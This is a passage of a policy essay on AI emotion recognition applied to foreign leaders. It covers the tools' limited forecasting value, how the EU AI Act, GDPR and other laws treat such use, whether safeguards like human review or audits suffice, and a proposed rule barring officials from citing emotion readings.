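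An accurate reading can also fail to influence decisions. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, raged at the German ambassador, Count Pourtalès, over the suggestion that Russia stay neutral if Austria attacked Serbia. Pourtalès left distraught and wrote in a diary, correctly, that war with Russia seemed unavoidable unless Austria backed down. Wong accepts that war may have come partly because leaders at home could not tell from a distance who was bluffing. The ambassador's understanding of Sazonov did not change the minds of the people who needed it, and an emotion score in a cable might have fared no better.

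### What one reading adds to a forecast

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a government will attack its neighbour within a month. A tool then reports that the leader sounded angry in a televised speech. In this invented example, the tool reports anger before 60% of attacks and in 30% of cases where no attack follows. The table shows the expected results in 1,000 such situations.

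| | Attack follows | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger reported | 30 | 285 | 315 |
| No anger reported | 20 | 665 | 685 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

An attack follows 30 of the 315 reports of anger, so a report of anger raises the probability of an attack from 5% to about 9.5%, and a report of no anger lowers it to about 3%. The probability stays low because attacks are rare, even though the tool reports anger twice as often before them as in other cases. If the ministry would evacuate its embassy only at 20%, neither reading would change its decision. If satellites showed troops massing before 90% of attacks and in 5% of other cases, such an image would raise the probability from 5% to about 49%.

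The gain shrinks further when the analyst already knows part of what the tool reports. Suppose the leader's words were hostile, and hostile words also come before 60% of attacks and in 30% of other cases. The transcript alone then raises the probability to 9.5%. A tool will tend to report anger in hostile speeches whether or not an attack is coming. If it reports anger in 90% of hostile speeches that precede an attack and 80% of those that don't, its report raises the probability only to 10.6%. An analyst who treated the transcript and the reading as independent would arrive at 17%, because they would be counting mostly the same evidence twice.

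The figures of 60% and 30% are also hard to obtain. Balakrishnan and colleagues list the scarcity of data on rare events as one of the two main obstacles to forecasting with AI, and they found in April 2025 that no system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. If a researcher had good footage from before ten attacks, and the tool reported anger before six of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. At the low end, a report of anger would slightly lower the estimated probability of an attack.

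### A test that would show real value

The voice studies all examined past events whose outcomes the researchers could look up. Hindsight makes it easy to find meaning in an expression, as Meng did with Trump's face after the tariff announcement. In a convincing test, analysts would write down probabilities before the event for questions with clear answers, such as whether a delegation will accept the current draft by the end of the month.

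All the analysts would receive the same cables, transcripts and news reports, and a random half would also receive the emotion readings. An organiser with no stake in the tool would fix the questions and the scoring rule in advance and publish every result. The usual rule is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Comparing the two groups' average scores over many questions would show whether the readings improved the forecasts.

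Two more groups would make the result easier to interpret. One would watch the video without any software, because the readings may only remind analysts to look at the leader. The other would receive realistic charts with scores shuffled between speeches. If the shuffled charts changed forecasts as much as the real ones did, the analysts would be reacting to the fact that the charts look like measurements.

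The number of forecasts needed to test emotion readings depends heavily on the questions chosen. In the invented example, perfect use of the readings would improve the average Brier score only from 0.0475 to 0.0466. The organiser would need roughly 1,200 independent forecasts to distinguish a difference that small from luck, and no ministry faces that many possible wars. If the event had a 50% chance of happening, the same tool would improve the score from 0.25 to 0.227, and about 160 forecasts would be enough. UN committee votes and rounds of trade talks happen often enough to supply them. Stanzel and Voelsen's program was tested this way on UN votes and only narrowly beat a forecast of no change.

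General-purpose AI models need to be tested on events that have not happened yet. Their training data may include how a past crisis ended, and a model trained on reports that a leader went to war can easily find anger in the speech that came before. If a tool only measures pitch, a ministry can safely test it on old speeches, without waiting for the outcomes.

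## What the law prohibits and what it leaves open

A ministry or firm planning such a test would first have to check whether it can legally use the software. The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for others it classes as high-risk, and requires transparency about some more. Emotion recognition comes up in all three groups, and the rules that apply depend on the setting and purpose. None of these rules mentions diplomats, so applying them to a foreign minister requires interpretation.

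### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the Act defines an emotion-recognition system as an AI system that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. The word "intentions" matters to diplomats because software that predicted a walkout from a negotiator's voice would meet the definition even if it never identified an emotion.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), detecting a smile, a frown or a raised voice is not emotion recognition, but inferring from it that someone is happy or angry is. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its presenters smile at the camera. A tool that reports an "angry attitude" instead of anger still counts as emotion recognition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

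This line is close to the one the evidence on faces suggests. Software that reports only that a minister lowered her brows and spoke faster is outside the definition. Software that measures only pitch, as in the study of US Supreme Court justices, also seems to be outside it. But if someone uses the pitch to predict a vote, the system is arguably inferring an intention.

Pain, fatigue and illness are not emotions under the guidelines, so the rules on emotion recognition would not cover a tool that reported a president looked tired. Nor would they cover one that was used to detect a neurological condition, although that is far more intrusive than scoring annoyance. Stress is harder to classify, but the Commission treats an employer who measures anxiety from stress levels as inferring emotion. A consultant's phrase "under strain" would therefore probably count as emotion recognition if software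 had produced it from a face or voice.

Sentiment analysis of written text falls outside the definition because text contains no biometric data. A ministry can run it on transcripts of a leader's speeches without triggering any of these rules. Giving a general-purpose model the video and asking how angry the leader looks may trigger them.

Regulators do not fully agree on what "biometric data" means. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, it covers only data that can confirm who someone is. The Commission points out that the AI Act's definition lacks this condition. The Dutch data protection authority, as DataGuidance reports, interprets the Act's definition in light of the GDPR's. The disagreement hardly matters for footage of a head of government, whose face and voice identify them anyway. But under the Dutch interpretation, a program that used only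 a list of brow and mouth movements might not be processing biometric data.

### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers selling, supplying and using these systems, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the ban. The legislators added it, but it is much narrower than the general prohibition that the EU's data protection bodies wanted.

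Recital 44, part of the Act's preamble, records "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition systems and lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability among their shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues judged the evidence on faces by the same three criteria, and the Commission's guidelines cite an article about their review. These concerns would support a wider ban, because a tool that misreads an employee will also misread a customer or a prime minister. The legislators limited the ban to work and education because employers and schools have power over the people they would be analysing.

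The exceptions are narrow. Medical use means treatment with approved medical devices and does not include checking whether staff are happy. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer may not use the software to prevent theft. An employer may use it to monitor stress in someone who works with dangerous chemicals, but not to look for burnout or depression in the office.

Whether the law allows emotion recognition depends on the setting. A call centre may not use it to track whether employees sound angry, but may use it to track whether customers do. It may also use the software to train staff, provided the results never reach the human resources department or affect anyone's job. A foreign ministry could apparently use such a tool to rehearse its negotiators on the same terms, but it could not use the tool to grade them after a summit.

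Whether the ban covers intentions is disputed. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, and the Future of Privacy Forum stresses that it prohibits "AI systems to infer emotions", not emotion-recognition systems in general. Read literally, the ban would allow an employer to use software that predicted from employees' voices who was about to resign, as long as it did not infer their emotions. The Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions too, to match the definition in Article 3(39). A court might prefer the literal wording because breaching the ban carries the Act's highest fines.

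Two other bans apply outside workplaces and schools. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, and the Commission accepts that it may cover some uses of emotion recognition. A negotiator who adjusts an offer after seeing an anger score is probably not breaking it. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer their political opinions, among other traits. An analyst tempted by Major and Tomašević's group averages to guess from facial scores whether an unfamiliar minister was a populist would risk breaking this ban.

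### High-risk duties and their new dates

Everywhere else, emotion recognition is lawful in principle, but point 1(c) of the Act's Annex III classes it as high-risk. Providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed, must manage its risks, check their training data, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. They must also ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, though the Act sets no figure. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions.

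The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples including police body cameras that flag aggressive posture, software that gauges the mood of a concert audience, and smart watches that track their owners' feelings. None of the examples involves a politician.

An emotion recognition system remains high-risk even if a person checks every result. The Act exempts systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as sorting files into folders, but the Commission does not count scoring or ranking as narrow procedural work. The exemption also never applies to profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, as a tool that scores a named minister's anger does. The cautious arrangement described earlier, in which software only suggests moments worth watching, would therefore still be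 high-risk.

An ordinary AI assistant may also be classed as high-risk. If a company presents its model as useful for almost everything, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales material suggested otherwise. If the company does exclude them consistently, a customer who uses the model for such a purpose may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. In theory, a ministry could become a provider because one desk officer asked a chatbot how angry a foreign minister looks. It is unclear for now whether one such question would be enough, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

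These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The legislators explained that technical standards and national systems for checking compliance were late, which made the rules more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The duties will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already in use before a cut-off date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A foreign ministry could therefore use an older tool for several more years before these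 duties applied.

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists two new prohibitions, on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Neither concerns emotion recognition. Another change could help officials test a tool for demographic bias. Measuring error rates by ethnicity usually means handling data about ethnicity, which EU law restricts. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to handle such data in exceptional cases, and the Omnibus extends this permission to deployers, with the same safeguards.

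The Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*.

### The duty to tell people

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required deployers of an emotion-recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, and to handle their data in line with data protection law. The only exception is for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. Faegre Drinker's *Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Member states decide to what extent their own public authorities can be fined.

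The guidance on this duty is further along than the guidance on high-risk systems. On 20 July the European Commission replaced a draft from May with a finished text, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). At that point the Commission had approved only the content, and the guidelines were to apply once every translation was ready. By early November the Commission's website listed them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

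This duty to disclose is a bigger obstacle to covert use than the workplace ban. A ministry that has to tell the other delegation about the software loses most of the reason for using it, because a negotiator who has been warned can fake expressions for the camera.

The duty is less clear for recordings. Article 50(3) refers to people "exposed" to a system, but does not specify whether that includes a minister whose televised speech an analyst scores a week later. The word ordinarily suggests someone in front of the camera while the system is running. The rule's purpose suggests a wider meaning, since it is even easier to read people without their knowledge from a recording. If the wider meaning is right, a firm must already tell leaders that it is scoring them, though it need not show that the scores are accurate until December 2027.

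### The national security exclusion

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the Act if they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. For example, the European Commission says the Act does not apply to a private operator engaged by an intelligence agency to gather intelligence. A police force that borrowed the same system for a criminal investigation would have to comply.

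The Court of Justice, as quoted by the European Commission, defines national security as protecting what a state needs to function and what matters most to its society. This includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Road safety and the administration of justice do not qualify. Governments define their own security interests, but the Court has held that invoking national security does not by itself free a government from EU law.

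A dual-use product, such as one sold to both an intelligence service and a supermarket chain, must comply with the Act. The intelligence service can still use it for national security without following the Act's rules, and it benefits from any testing the company did for its other customers. A product built only for intelligence services is exempt from the Act. Intelligence services, which might base the most serious decisions on emotion readings, could therefore have the least tested tools.

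### Four users

The table gives the likeliest answers for four kinds of user and marks those that remain unsettled.

| User | Does the Act apply? | Is the use banned? | Must the user tell the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | No, if the purpose is only national security | No | No |
| Foreign ministry or EU diplomatic service | Usually (unsettled) | Probably not (unsettled) | Yes, where the Act applies |
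| Risk consultancy | Yes, if clients in the EU use the scores | Probably not (unsettled) | Probably (unsettled for recordings) |
| Academic study | No, if the system exists only for research (otherwise unsettled) | Probably not | Unsettled for ordinary products |

#### An intelligence service

The Act does not cover an EU member state's intelligence service that uses an AI tool to score a hostile leader's speeches and judge the risk of an attack. The service need not tell anyone it is doing this or document how well the tool works.

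The position changes if the service passes its scores to officials preparing for talks on airline routes. The scores then serve an ordinary civilian purpose, and the Act covers a security system that someone uses for other purposes, even temporarily. However, it is unsettled whether an official who only reads a written assessment is "using" the system that produced it. Economic intelligence raises a similar problem, because another country's position on tariffs seldom threatens to destabilise the state.

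#### A ministry or the EU at the negotiating table

A foreign ministry might host talks, film the visiting delegation and use software to score the chief negotiator's facial expressions. If the talks are about troops on a border, the ministry can make a good case for the national security exclusion. Talks about a tax treaty hardly fit the Court's description, and a ministry that used one system for both would have to follow the Act at least for the tax treaty. Article 2(3) also excludes areas outside the scope of EU law, and a government might argue that its dealings with foreign states are such an area. That argument is untested and would be weakest on subjects that the EU itself regulates.

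The EU's own bodies have less freedom because the exclusion protects the powers of member states. The Commission considers even Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, to be covered by the Act. The Act probably also covers the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, except perhaps when it is supporting a military mission. It also covers the Commission's own officials, who negotiate the EU's trade agreements. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* gives €750,000 as the maximum fine for EU institutions, bodies and agencies that breach the duty to inform.

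If the Act applies, the workplace ban might apply too. The Commission defines a workplace as any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks assigned by their employer or by an organisation they are affiliated to. A conference room where diplomats are working fits that definition. The Commission's list of banned practices includes monitoring the emotional tone of a team's video calls.

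The ban's purpose, however, suggests that it does not cover a visiting negotiator. The legislators were concerned about people with power over workers, and a host ministry cannot dismiss or demote a visitor. In this respect the negotiator is like a call centre's customer, whose mood the company may analyse, although the negotiator is at work and the customer is not. The Commission also tolerates systems that incidentally pick up workers, such as a stadium's security staff, but only because the aim is not to assess them. That reasoning does not extend to a ministry whose aim is to assess the negotiator.

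The ban probably does not cover the visiting delegation. If being at work were enough, it would also be illegal for a journalist to run emotion recognition on a minister's speech in parliament, and nothing in the Act's reasoning about power suggests that legislators wanted that. But the Commission's broad definition supports a reasonable argument that the delegation is covered, and violating the ban carries the highest fines in the Act. The safety exception would be little help. A government could argue that a ceasefire saves lives, but the Commission asks whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose, and negotiators can always ask more questions instead.

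The ministry's own negotiators are clearly its employees, so any system in the room would have to leave them out of its analysis, or at least have safeguards to keep its readings of them from affecting their careers.

#### A risk consultancy

A consultancy that scores finance ministers' press conferences for investors cannot claim to be protecting national security. The Act can apply even if the consultancy is based in London or New York, because it covers providers and deployers outside the EU when the system's output is used there. Quoting an anger score in a note to a client in Frankfurt would probably be enough.

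A press conference is part of a minister's job, so the question of whether the workplace ban applies comes up again. By the same argument about power, the scoring is high-risk but not banned. The consultancy may already have to tell the minister about the scoring. From December 2027 it will have the duties of a deployer, and the heavier duties of a provider if it built the tool itself.

It can avoid all this by analysing transcripts, a method that already compares well with voice analysis in forecasting what central banks will do. It can also have an employee watch the press conference and write that the minister looked strained. That judgement may be no more accurate than the software's, but the Act does not regulate human impressions.

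#### An academic study

The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university laboratory that trained its own network on parliamentary debates could easily rely on this exemption.

Political scientists more often use existing software. The Trinity College Dublin researchers, for example, used commercial products that were not developed only for science. Read literally, the exclusion would not cover a team that did the same today, and the team might have to inform all 71 politicians in the footage. A court could well read the exclusion more broadly, since the Act also aims to support research. The same rules apply to free software, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk systems or those subject to the duty to inform.

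The exclusion would not protect a researcher who lent a tool to a ministry for live talks, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act has special rules for such testing, which include participants' informed consent. Those rules might apply to a trial like the one described earlier, in which some analysts receive emotion readings before making their forecasts, if the tool was not yet on the market. The analysts could easily consent, but it is unclear whether a leader whose speeches the tool analysed would count as a participant.

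### Data protection law

Data protection law applies alongside the AI Act. Hungary's data protection authority had already used it against emotion recognition in 2022, when it fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000). The bank's software searched recordings of customer service calls for keywords and estimated the speakers' emotional state. The bank used the results to identify dissatisfied customers for staff to call back.

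The bank relied on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets an organisation use personal data without consent if its interests outweigh those of the people concerned. The authority found that the bank had not weighed these interests properly, had not told customers clearly about the analysis and had not given them a real chance to object. The decision was based on these failures of fairness and openness, so more accurate software would not have changed it.

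A consultancy in the EU that scored ministers' voices would probably rely on the same ground. Its case would be stronger in one respect, because ministers expect strangers to study their press conferences, whereas people who phone a bank do not expect it to assess their mood. But the bank's customers knew they were dealing with the bank, and a minister may never have heard of the consultancy. The GDPR requires organisations to inform people whose data they obtained from elsewhere unless this would take disproportionate effort, and writing to one finance ministry would take little effort.

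Inferences about health carry more legal risk. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as when the person has clearly made the information public. A president who appears on television has made their face public, but not a diagnosis that software derives from it. Estimating a leader's illness may therefore fall outside the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition and still break data protection law.

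Governments have more freedom than firms. The GDPR does not cover national security, or what member states do under the EU's common foreign and security policy. A ministry that profiled a foreign leader while working on joint sanctions would therefore be exempt. Bilateral talks on taxes or student exchanges are less clearly exempt. EU institutions follow a separate data protection regulation with similar rules.

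### Outside the EU

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's ban and relies mainly on data protection law. In October 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations against emotion analysis, which it regarded as immature and potentially discriminatory. The law has an exemption for national security and separate rules for the intelligence services.

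The United States has no federal statute on emotion recognition. Illinois requires private companies to obtain written consent before they collect voiceprints or scans of people's face geometry, but the law does not bind government agencies. The rule closest to diplomacy was in the Biden administration's October 2024 framework for the use of AI in national security. It barred agencies from inferring a person's emotional state from data about them without a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of consenting government staff.

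This framework covered the users that the EU's Act leaves out, but it did not rule out an intelligence agency arguing that understanding a foreign leader was a lawful and justified reason for using emotion recognition. In January 2025 the Trump administration ordered a review of its predecessor's AI policies, so the restriction may no longer hold.

China's Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric data as sensitive, and organisations need a specific purpose, real necessity and usually separate consent to use it. The law also covers organisations abroad that analyse the behaviour of people in China, so on paper it could apply to a European firm that scores a Chinese minister's speeches. Chinese regulators do not try to prevent emotion recognition in itself. Draft rules published by the internet regulator in December 2025 would require providers of human-like chatbots to assess users'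 emotions and step in when someone seems distressed.

In 2021 the data protection committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, called for a ban on linking emotion recognition to hiring, insurance or education. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires governments to protect human rights when they use AI, but it does not prohibit emotion recognition. It also lets them exempt activities that protect their national security interests.

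Leaders might also be able to complain to the European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the same organisation. In 2023 it allowed two people living outside the United Kingdom to complain about interception by British intelligence agencies. A foreign minister might in principle bring a similar complaint about covert emotion scoring, but would first have to find out about it.

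## Whether safeguards would be enough

The law leaves ministries, intelligence services and risk firms largely free to score foreign leaders' emotions, so tighter limits would have to come from their own rules. Supporters of limited use think a few safeguards would make the tools acceptable. The case for exclusion depends on the claim that safeguards don't fix the tools' faults, which is more convincing for some safeguards than for others.

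### A person who makes the final judgement

Nearly every proposal for limited use has an analyst look at the software's output and then decide. Automation bias could undermine this safeguard, though the best evidence from national security tasks comes from experiments with aircraft, not faces.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After most answers, participants received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong. Participants changed 23% of their answers. When the advice was attributed to AI, the probability of switching was 19% for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% for those in the middle and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Many diplomats have used an AI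 assistant without learning much about how it works, so they may be near the peak.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets changed 14% of their answers and the public 23%. On the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture gave the answer, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. The researchers think military training may explain the cadets' caution. Skill is another possible explanation, because people who can do a task have less reason to take advice, and the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing.

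Conditions in these experiments favoured human judgement more than those in a ministry would. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice and had five practice rounds with immediate feedback. An analyst can also write down a view first, but nobody will tell them afterwards whether the minister was really angry. Without that feedback, analysts can't learn when to overrule the software.

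Some studies find no automation bias. In three Dutch experiments published in 2022, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people, including 1,345 civil servants, gave an algorithm's advice no more weight than a human expert's. In one experiment, though, members of the public followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a group stereotype. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that users' biases may compound a biased system's errors. Users would therefore probably be least likely to question a false anger score when the leader's country already had a reputation for hostility.

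AI advice can also help forecasters. In an experiment with 991 people, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that access to an AI assistant improved forecasts by 24% to 28%, even when the assistant was designed to be overconfident. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports no sign that people on an elite forecasting platform had drifted towards AI models' predictions, although the test had only a 23% chance of detecting such a drift. But people can check much of what a forecasting assistant tells them against news reports and past events.

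Human review works best when the reviewer can check the tool. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective remedies for automation bias make people verify the advice independently. Participants in the aircraft task could look at the wing tips again, but an analyst who doubts an anger score has only the same face to check it against.

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Human reviewers can also reject correct output. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

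### Acting only where several tools agree

Vogel and Ahmad suggest that users act only where several systems agree within a set tolerance. This filters out mistakes that the tools don't share, so it helps less the more often they make the same ones. In the invented speech described earlier, only 14% of the tool's anger flags were right. If a ministry added a second tool with the same error rates, and the two tools' mistakes were independent, the speaker would be angry in 57% of the frames that both flag. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.77, the figure would be only 16%.

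*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that average correlation between the forecasting errors of three major AI models. Those errors were about future events, and emotion tools may behave differently. The older programs in the Dublin tests, by contrast, agreed so little about Chinese politicians that an analyst following this rule would have almost nothing to act on. The expressions that pass this rule will also tend to be the most obvious ones, which a viewer would notice without help and a leader can most easily stage.

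### Reporting uncertainty

Confidence scores don't reliably protect people from wrong answers, so a ministry that required one with every reading could still be misled. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters who checked facts alone with raters who had several kinds of AI help. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and confidence did worse than those without help. If unassisted raters would have got 70% of these cases right, the measured effect would lower that to about 62%, or to 55% if raters also saw the model's evidence and reasoning. Showing everything except the confidence score would give 52%, so the score made little difference.

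An emotion tool's confidence score also measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, still sells facial emotion predictions with a confidence level from 0 to 100. The company warns in its documentation, *Emotion*, that a prediction does not determine a person's internal emotional state and that customers should not use it that way. A reading of "angry, 92" indicates high confidence that the face looks like the faces people label angry. It doesn't show how often a particular minister scowls while concentrating, or whether the minister is bluffing.

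An honest briefing might therefore read: "The software rates the minister's face as angry. We do not know whether this makes a walkout more or less likely." A competent editor would question including these sentences, because they don't help the reader judge the risk of a walkout.

### Validating the tool on one leader

Calibrating a tool to one leader is the most useful technical safeguard because it deals with errors such as the one caused by heavy brows. A ministry can count false flags using ordinary footage, but it needs examples of the leader looking angry to learn how often the tool misses that anger. If anger appears in 2% of moments, 300 labelled moments contain about six examples. A tool that caught five of the six might have a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to over 99%. Finding 50 examples would mean labelling about 2,500 moments, and the examples would need to come from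 more than one outburst.

Testing the tool against a leader's later decisions would avoid relying on observers' labels, but few leaders make the same kind of decision often enough for a reliable test. Validation is most practical for someone like a trade negotiator who has attended dozens of rounds of talks, but colleagues who sat through those rounds probably already know the negotiator well.

### Independent audit

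An auditor could measure error rates for different groups, check that analysts recorded their own views first, and find out whether anyone had used a tool outside its approved purpose. These checks would catch careless use, and they matter because most government AI pilot projects lack systematic evaluation, according to Digital Watch's report of the Belfer panel. But audits can come late. The US airport programme had been running for six years when it was audited.

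Passing an audit may also make people trust a tool too much. In the West Point experiment, the researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the advisers described as tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it would be if the label were accurate, but in the experiment those advisers were no more likely to be right. If auditors certified that an emotion tool matched human raters, analysts might easily take the certificate to mean that it detected feelings.

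A ministry that adopted all these safeguards would make fewer mistakes than one that bought a product and used it without them. It could remove much of the bias between groups and most of the careless use. It would still not know what the leader felt or whether the display was sincere, because every check compares the tool with other observers, other tools or its own past output. The premise that safeguards don't repair the faults is therefore too strong for errors in reading expressions, but about right for errors in interpreting them, which only testing against later events could address.

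### What an exclusion rule would cover

A workable rule would forbid officials and contractors, when preparing an assessment, to use software that infers the emotions or intentions of identified leaders and negotiators from their faces or voices. This is narrower than ARTICLE 19's proposed ban because it covers only one use of the technology and does not restrict development or sale. The table applies the rule to some likely cases.

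| Activity | Under the rule |
|---|---|
| Scoring a named minister's anger from a televised speech for a briefing | Barred |
| Predicting a walkout from a negotiator's voice | Barred |
| Asking an AI assistant how nervous a president looks, and using the answer | Barred |
| Transcribing and translating a speech | Allowed |
| Sentiment analysis of transcripts and press statements | Allowed |
| An ambassador's impression, labelled as such | Allowed |
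| Academic research, including tests of these tools on old speeches | Allowed, if desk officers don't receive readings of individuals |

Software that only measures pitch or brow movements is a borderline case. The simplest solution is to allow analysts to use it to find moments in a recording, but bar anyone from citing its measurements as signs of anger or resolve.

The rule would leave diplomats with most of the AI tools they have asked for. The Belfer researchers described prototypes for live transcription and tracking each party's position. Stanzel and Voelsen suggest software that compares successive drafts of an agreement, finds states that propose similar changes, and detects how positive or urgent an official statement is. They think diplomatic documents may suit this kind of analysis because their wording is so formal that departures from it stand out. A colleague can check any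 of these results against the text.

#### Standards, contracts and pledges

Intelligence agencies could add the rule to their analytic standards. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 already requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain uncertainties and separate information from judgement. An added sentence could bar them from citing emotion readings of foreign leaders. Analysts would also need to label human impressions, for example as "the ambassador's impression from one meeting".

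Similarly, US military courts have excluded polygraph results since 1991. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1998, partly because experts did not agree that the test was reliable. Government agencies went on using polygraphs to screen their own staff. A rule about evidence can therefore work without a ban on the device, but people may still use the device elsewhere.

Procurement rules would cover products that ministries buy for purposes other than emotion recognition. A media-monitoring or meeting service may include emotion scores that nobody asked for, and the contract could require the supplier to switch them off. A contract with a risk firm could require it to disclose how it reached any statement about a leader's state of mind, and to keep its working notes for inspection.

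Negotiating parties could also add a promise not to analyse faces and voices to their usual agreements about recording and phones, but it would be hard to enforce. In January 2014, after reports that the United States had monitored the German chancellor's phone, President Barack Obama promised not to monitor the communications of leaders of close allies unless there was a compelling national security purpose. The allies had no way to confirm that he kept this promise. A pledge for a particular set of talks could include a condition that the parties can observe, such as having no cameras in the room.

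### What technology companies already prohibit

In the best-known withdrawal from this market, Microsoft closed the emotion feature of its Azure Face service to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. Microsoft (2022) explained that experts did not agree on a definition of "emotions", that inferences did not generalise well across uses, regions and groups of people, and that the feature raised privacy concerns. It withdrew the feature even though Azure Face had been the most accurate product on film stills in the test by Küntzler and colleagues.

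The withdrawal was narrower than many people assumed. Microsoft kept the technology for controlled uses that help people with disabilities, such as its Seeing AI app. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the decision applied only to Azure Face and to open access for outside developers. Microsoft later adopted a broader restriction. The April 2025 version of its code of conduct for business customers forbids them to infer emotional states from faces, movements or speech patterns.

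Other companies' rules vary. Anthropic added its restriction on emotion recognition in 2024, with interrogation as an example (*Updating our Usage Policy*, 2024). Its current *Usage Policy* is not limited to faces and voices, so it might also cover inferring a minister's feelings from a transcript. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) are less direct.

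| Company | Rule on reading emotions | Room for a ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No inferring emotional states from faces, movements or speech | No exception for governments |
| Anthropic | No inferring a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Contracts with some government customers may adjust the rules |
| OpenAI | No inferring emotions at work or in education; no classifying individuals by biometric data | Approval needed for intelligence uses; case-by-case exceptions |
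| Google | No specific rule on emotions; no using biometric data without legally required consent | Exceptions where public benefits substantially outweigh harms |
| AWS | Emotion predictions on sale, but not as evidence of inner feelings | Any lawful use that respects this limit |

OpenAI's policy could be read as either allowing or prohibiting emotion recognition in diplomacy. Scoring a foreign minister's face looks like classifying an individual by biometric data, but the company mentions emotion inference only in workplaces and education. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* mentions the same two settings.

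These policies support the argument for exclusion, since companies with a commercial interest in selling the capability have limited it. But the policies are a poor substitute for a ministry's own rule, because companies can change them or make exceptions, and can't easily see why a customer uploaded a speech. The policies also don't bind anyone who runs a free toolkit or an open model on their own computers.

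### Objections to a rule

Critics of a ban will say that rivals will use the tools anyway. If the readings don't improve forecasts, a government that refuses them loses nothing, while its rivals add a source of error to their own analysis. Those errors could still be dangerous, because a government that misreads a calm president as bluffing may escalate. Each side therefore has a reason to publish evidence of the tools' failures and to seek a mutual pledge. If the tools do improve forecasts, the objection is serious, so the rule should leave room for research.

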